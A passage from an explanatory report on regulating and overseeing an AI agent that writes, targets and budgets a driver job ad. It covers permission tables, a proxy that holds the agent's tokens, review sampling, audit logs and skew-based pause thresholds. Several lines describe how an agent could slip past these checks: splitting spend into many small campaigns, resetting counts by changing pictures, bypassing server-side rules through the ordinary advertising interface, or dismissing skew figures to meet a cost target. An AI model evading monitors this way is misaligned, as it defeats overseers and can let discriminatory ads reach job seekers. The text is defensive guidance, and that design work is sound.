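The federal government has no rule specific to AI in job advertising, and the Trump administration wants states to have fewer AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to identify state AI laws and challenge them in court. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes Colorado's rewrite of its AI law as a likely response to federal moves like these.

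An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a statute that does. Lawsuits are the more immediate threat to the state laws. Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged Colorado's first law in federal court, and its case could still delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The California and Illinois rules may be harder to challenge, because they apply long-standing bans on employment discrimination to a new tool. Employers that delay compliance in the hope of federal relief are taking a considerable risk.

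### The United Kingdom and Ontario

The United Kingdom has no AI-specific law on recruitment. Its data protection law, as in force since February 5, 2026, lets organizations of any size make significant decisions about people entirely by software. They must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and get human intervention. An automatic rejection on Indeed would count as such a decision. Regulators have generally not treated an ordinary targeted ad as a significant decision, though missing a job is a bigger loss than missing a sale. The government's 2024 guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, discusses targeted job ads but is voluntary.

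Since January 1, 2026, the Canadian province of Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They must keep a copy of each posting for three years after taking it down. They don't have to disclose that AI wrote the posting or chose who would see it.

### The driver campaign under each rule

Suppose the parcel company has 60 employees and runs the same campaign in each place. Its agent writes the listing, buys the ads, moves the budget and rejects some applicants.

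| Rule | Does it cover the advertising? | Who has the duty | What the company must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the agent or platform profiles people | Provider and deployer | Oversee and monitor the agent, keep logs, inform people | December 2, 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Platform | Nothing | August 2023 for the largest platforms |
| California civil rights rules | Yes | Employers with 5 or more workers, and their agents | Avoid discrimination, keep data for four years | October 1, 2025 |
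| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes, as part of recruitment | Employers with 1 or more workers | Avoid discriminatory effects, give notice | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Developer and deployer | Give notice, explain rejections, offer human review | January 1, 2027, unless delayed |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Employers and employment agencies | Get a yearly audit if the agent scores applicants | July 5, 2023 |
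| UK data protection law | Probably not | Whoever decides by software alone | Allow a challenge and human intervention | February 5, 2026 |
| Ontario posting rule | Only the listing's text | Employers with 25 or more workers | Disclose AI screening | January 1, 2026 |

An employer that builds its own recruiting agent could have to meet all the legal duties with little of the information it needs. If the parcel company connects a general-purpose assistant such as Claude to its ad account and tells it to recruit, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act, because it has given the assistant a new purpose. It would then have to document, test and register a system built on a model it didn't train and can't inspect. The assistant's maker would normally have to help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In Colorado, a developer must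 give its customers documentation only if it sold or intended the system for decisions such as hiring.

California's rules, Ontario's rules and Title VII in the US don't cover a firm with four workers, but it can buy the same agent as a large company and reach the same 300,000 people. The EU's AI Act does cover it, with some simplified paperwork, but such a small firm is unlikely to know that a chatbot with an ad account counts as a high-risk system.

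The largest gap is in testing. None of these rules requires anyone to count how many women saw the driver ad. New York's audit starts after people have applied, and Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before it took effect. The AI Act requires the provider to test the agent, but an agent that passes can still run a skewed campaign once real ad prices and a platform's predictions affect who sees the ads. California comes closest, because employers there must keep records of each applicant's sex, race and national origin, as far as other laws allow. The parcel company would already have figures showing that only 45 of its 194 applicants were women, but no rule would require it to check them while the ads were still running.

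## Setting limits on the agent and reviewing its work

The parcel company therefore has to decide for itself how much freedom to give the agent and who reviews the results. A sensible first step is to sort the agent's possible actions by how much harm a mistake could do before anyone noticed.

| The agent may do this alone | A person must approve this | Software always blocks this |
|---|---|---|
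| Read reports | Publish a listing or an ad | Labelling a job ad as anything but EMPLOYMENT |
| Draft listings and paused campaigns | Change the text, picture, location or goal | Targeting by sex, age or postcode |
| Move money between channels, keeping at least $800 on each | Add or drop a channel, or use a list of people as an audience | Certifying that a setting or list is lawful |
| Pause the whole campaign | Raise the total budget | Restarting a stopped campaign, or editing the limits or the log |

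The agent may pause the whole campaign but not individual ads. Pausing only the ad on the community page would shift the campaign towards the mostly male sports sites, just as cutting that page's budget would.

### Enforcing the limits

The first controls to set are Meta's account rules, which can make an agent read-only or require approval for its actions. Since July 2026, companies have also been able to set these rules through software for many accounts at once. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with strict rules and widening the agent's permissions as confidence grows.

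The rules apply to a whole ad account, which is another reason to keep a separate account for recruitment. Meta describes them as controls on its server for agents, so a company should not assume that they still hold if the agent uses its access token with Meta's ordinary advertising interface. Meta's setup guide tells developers to give that token permission both to read and to manage ads. The rules don't cover Google, LinkedIn or the community page.

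The safest design puts a small program between the agent and all the platforms. The program checks the agent's proposals against the table and passes on the ones it accepts. Only the program holds the tokens, so the agent can't go around it. A company with 60 employees may not be able to build this. If so, it should buy an agent that works this way or require approval for every change.

Spending limits should apply to the whole account, because an agent with a $500 limit per campaign could open ten campaigns. Skew should be measured separately for each vacancy. A Stanford-led study of hiring software, reported by Fortune (2026), found that pooling data across positions and employers can hide disparities. If the audience for the parcel company's driver ads is 65% men and the audience for its office ads is 35% men, the account as a whole can look balanced.

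### Approving every change or a sample

Suppose the agent proposes 60 changes a week and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes five hours. Reviewing a random sample of six takes half an hour, but if one of the 60 changes is bad, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it. If a faulty template makes 20 of them bad, a sample of six has a 92% chance of including at least one.

Reviewing a sample of the agent's changes usually catches repeated mistakes but often misses rare ones. The company should therefore require approval for any single change that could do serious harm, such as targeting a new audience, and sample the small ones, such as moving $50 between channels. Even if 20 sampled changes contain no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost 14%. It takes about 100 changes without a fault to bring that figure below 3%.

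Fixed software checks, such as the blocked actions in the table, can cover every change at almost no cost, but they catch only the problems someone thought to list. A second model can detect that all the pictures show young men, or that the agent has centered the circle far from the depot for no stated reason. But it can miss problems unpredictably and may accept a bad change because the agent explained it well. The company should give the second model the settings and pictures without the agent's explanation and, as with the listing, allow it only to raise objections.

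### Whether human reviewers catch bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether people correct a biased AI recommendation. The researchers recruited 528 people online in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable hiring tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on which study group the participant was in. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who left out the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people from one racial or ethnic group and one from the other.

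The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could set the level of bias. Participants showed no significant racial preference when they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. For well-paid jobs, they picked mostly white candidates about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the bias was milder and modelled on real systems, participants favored white candidates at almost exactly the same rate as the AI.

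In some conditions, participants followed recommendations they thought were poor, and hiring experience made no clear difference. The University of Washington (2025) concluded that even people who can recognize the bias may not be able to overcome it. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and the candidates were so similar that the AI's recommendation was one of the few differences between them.

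In an earlier experiment for the European Commission, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had a model that ignored sex and nationality, and some had a model that favored men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its model as readily as others followed the fair one. People working alone tended to favor women, while those with the biased model tended to favor men.

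The professionals followed both models only loosely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time. In later interviews, they asked for better guidance on when to overrule a model, and some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own decisions so they can see their patterns.

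Newer field data are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 by Jobindex, the Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 people from a CV database. The recruiter could look through them or go straight to searching the database by hand.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of selection, relative to men's |
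|---|---|
| Software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters improved on the software, and those who used both did best. However, recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, partly by difficulty and industry, so the gap between the last two rows may reflect differences between the jobs. The system hid names, photographs and sex, and recruiters looked at over 100 CVs per vacancy on average. Unlike the people in the experiments, they could find candidates the software had not suggested.

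In the driver campaign, a reviewer who reads only the finished listing sees fewer alternatives than anyone in these studies, since even the Washington participants could read the résumés the AI had passed over. The listing can be faultless even if the ad goes only to past applicants, 90% of them men, or the agent spends $1,800 of the $2,000 on sports and gaming sites. Approving the text would then create a record of human oversight, although the reviewer never checked who would get the ad or how the agent spent the budget.

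Nobody appears to have tested how well people review job ads. Reviewers may be better at spotting a phrase like "young guys" than at noticing a pattern in their own choices, so the evidence against human review is weaker for an ad's wording than for its audience and budget.

Recruiters seem to underestimate how much the AI decides. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. Most felt in control of hiring, but AI tools were writing their job descriptions and scoring guides, often with little checking. One recruiter "almost blindly" moved applicants to interviews once an agent had approved them, and still felt in control because the agent did only what she told it to. The interviews show how this happens, but the sample is too small, and not random, so they can't show how common it is.

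The parcel company's reviewer should therefore approve the campaign as a whole, on one page that the software fills in directly from the settings. The page should show the ad as people will see it, its category, a map of the area, the source of any list, and the budget for each channel. It should also show what the agent rejected, such as a second community page that cost $15 per application. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) calls a click on "approve" for an unexplained recommendation "a weak checkpoint". The reviewer could also write down the job's real requirements before opening the agent's draft, then compare the two.

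### What the record must contain

If Julia complains a year later, an outsider should be able to work out from the record who saw the ad and why.

| Entry | What to keep | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The manager's exact words and any old listings given to the agent | Whether "young guys" came from a person |
| Model | Name, version and standing instructions | Whether the agent changed after an update |
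| Settings | Every request sent, with the platform's reply | Whether a rejected job ad came back under another label |
| Edits | Each text, picture and budget, with the time and the agent's reason | Which version people saw on a given day |
| Approvals | Who approved or refused, when, and the page they saw | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
| Delivery | Views and reach by sex and age for each version, the baseline, and applicant totals | When a skew began, and whether anyone acted on it |

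According to Meta's *Activity logs*, an agent or a person can retrieve the changes to an ad account and filter them by object, date, event type or user. The log covers only the ad account, so it won't include the manager's brief or changes on other platforms. If the agent signs in through the manager's account, its changes will probably appear under the manager's name, so the agent should have its own login.

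In *llms.txt for developers.facebook.com*, a page of instructions for AI tools, Meta asks agents to give their name and version with every request and recommends that they also name their model. The agent supplies this information itself and may leave out the model, and a label such as "GPT-4o" may cover several versions. The parcel company should keep the exact model version in its own record, which the agent can add to but not change.

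To test the record, the company can give it to someone who had no part in the campaign and ask them who saw the ad on the third day and which decision caused that. If they need the operations manager's help to answer, the record is missing an entry.

### When to stop the driver campaign

The company needs to set its stopping points before launch. These limits are based on variance from the adults near the depot, half of whom are men. Suppose $2,000 buys 20,000 views.

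| Views | Spent so far | Pause if variance reaches | Which means one sex has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $30 | 0.15 | 65% of views |
| 1,000 | $100 | 0.10 | 60% of views |
| 5,000 | $500 | 0.05 | 55% of views |

The first limit is loose because early figures are unreliable. If each person has seen the ad three times, 300 views represent only 100 people. A limit of 0.10 would then stop about 1 in 18 perfectly fair campaigns, while 0.15 would stop about 1 in 300. Meta's correction also takes a few hours to work, so a strict limit at 300 views could stop a campaign that was about to improve.

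A campaign whose audience is really 65% men has about an even chance of being stopped at 300 views and will almost certainly be stopped by 1,000. The company would find the problem after spending $100 instead of $2,000. Software outside the agent should get the figures from Meta and pause the campaign, because an agent with a target for low cost per application has a reason to dismiss the gap.

The company's HR manager has until the end of the next working day to change the ad, add a channel, or accept the gap and write down why. The operations manager wants 40 drivers quickly, so they may stop the campaign but not restart it. If nobody decides, the campaign stays paused. A pause delays hiring by a day or so, which matters little unless the depot is already short of drivers.

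Some events should stop the campaign on every channel at once, regardless of the figures. They include a job ad without the employment label, a change that nobody approved, and a day without viewer figures from Meta. Meta lets the account holder revoke an agent's access at any time, but ads already running would presumably continue, so someone should pause them before revoking access.

The sports sites and the community page may not report viewers by sex, so the company may have to rely on applicants' voluntary forms for those channels. After 60 applications, the share of men has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so this check will catch only a large shift. The $800 minimum protects the mix of applicants on these channels better than any measurement the company can afford.

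### Dividing the work with the vendor and the platform

A small employer can't do all of this alone, and some of the information never reaches it.

| | Before launch | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Writes the brief, sets the limits and the baseline, names the reviewer | Approves changes, decides after a pause |
| Vendor | Builds the limits into its software, tests the agent | Keeps the log, announces model changes |
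| Platform | Offers account rules, checks that job ads carry the right label | Corrects delivery, reports who saw the ad |

The vendor is best placed to build the program that blocks forbidden actions, because it can do so once for all its customers. The employer should still choose the numbers, such as the $800 minimum, since the vendor doesn't know the local channels. Before buying, the employer should ask for a copy of the full log, a stop button that works on every channel, and notice before the vendor changes the model. If the parcel company itself connects a general assistant to its ad account, it also has to do the vendor's work.

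Only the platform knows which eligible people its software did not show a job ad to. Meta could save employers much of the measuring by showing each employer its own variance figure, which Meta already calculates to run its correction system.

### How the checks can fail unnoticed

If Meta's report comes back empty, a badly written script may count zero men and zero women, find no gap, and let the campaign continue. The script should treat an empty report as a failure.

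The agent can also avoid a check by accident. If it divides 20,000 views among 80 small campaigns, each gets 250 views and none reaches the first checkpoint. If the count restarts whenever the agent changes the picture, an agent that changes it every day may never reach 1,000. The software should therefore count views for the whole vacancy as well as for each version.

A filter that checks a listing's text for banned phrases will miss "young team" if it appears in an image. Someone may also loosen a rule for one urgent vacancy and forget to restore it. Companies can now manage Meta's rules through software, so a script can reapply the approved rules every night and report any differences.

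Failures in human review are harder to notice than software failures. If a reviewer approves 200 changes in a row, the agent may be very good or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Approval times help show which, since nobody can check a map, a list and a budget in four seconds. Logs can also go unread. One recruiter who spoke to Surati and colleagues kept full transcripts of candidate interviews but said that people very rarely went back to them.

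*Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of AI screening published in November 2026, points out that few tools exist for checking whether a particular set-up works as its designers intended. It supplies one for résumé screening, but the parcel company needs one for advertising and can make a simple version by planting faults. Once a month, someone other than the reviewer could add three faults to a test account where no ad can run: a men-only audience, a picture containing the words "young team" and a false viewer report showing 70% men. The software should reject the audience, the reviewer should refuse the picture, and the false report should trigger a pause. Even if the reviewer catches all of ten planted faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, so the company should accumulate results from month to month.
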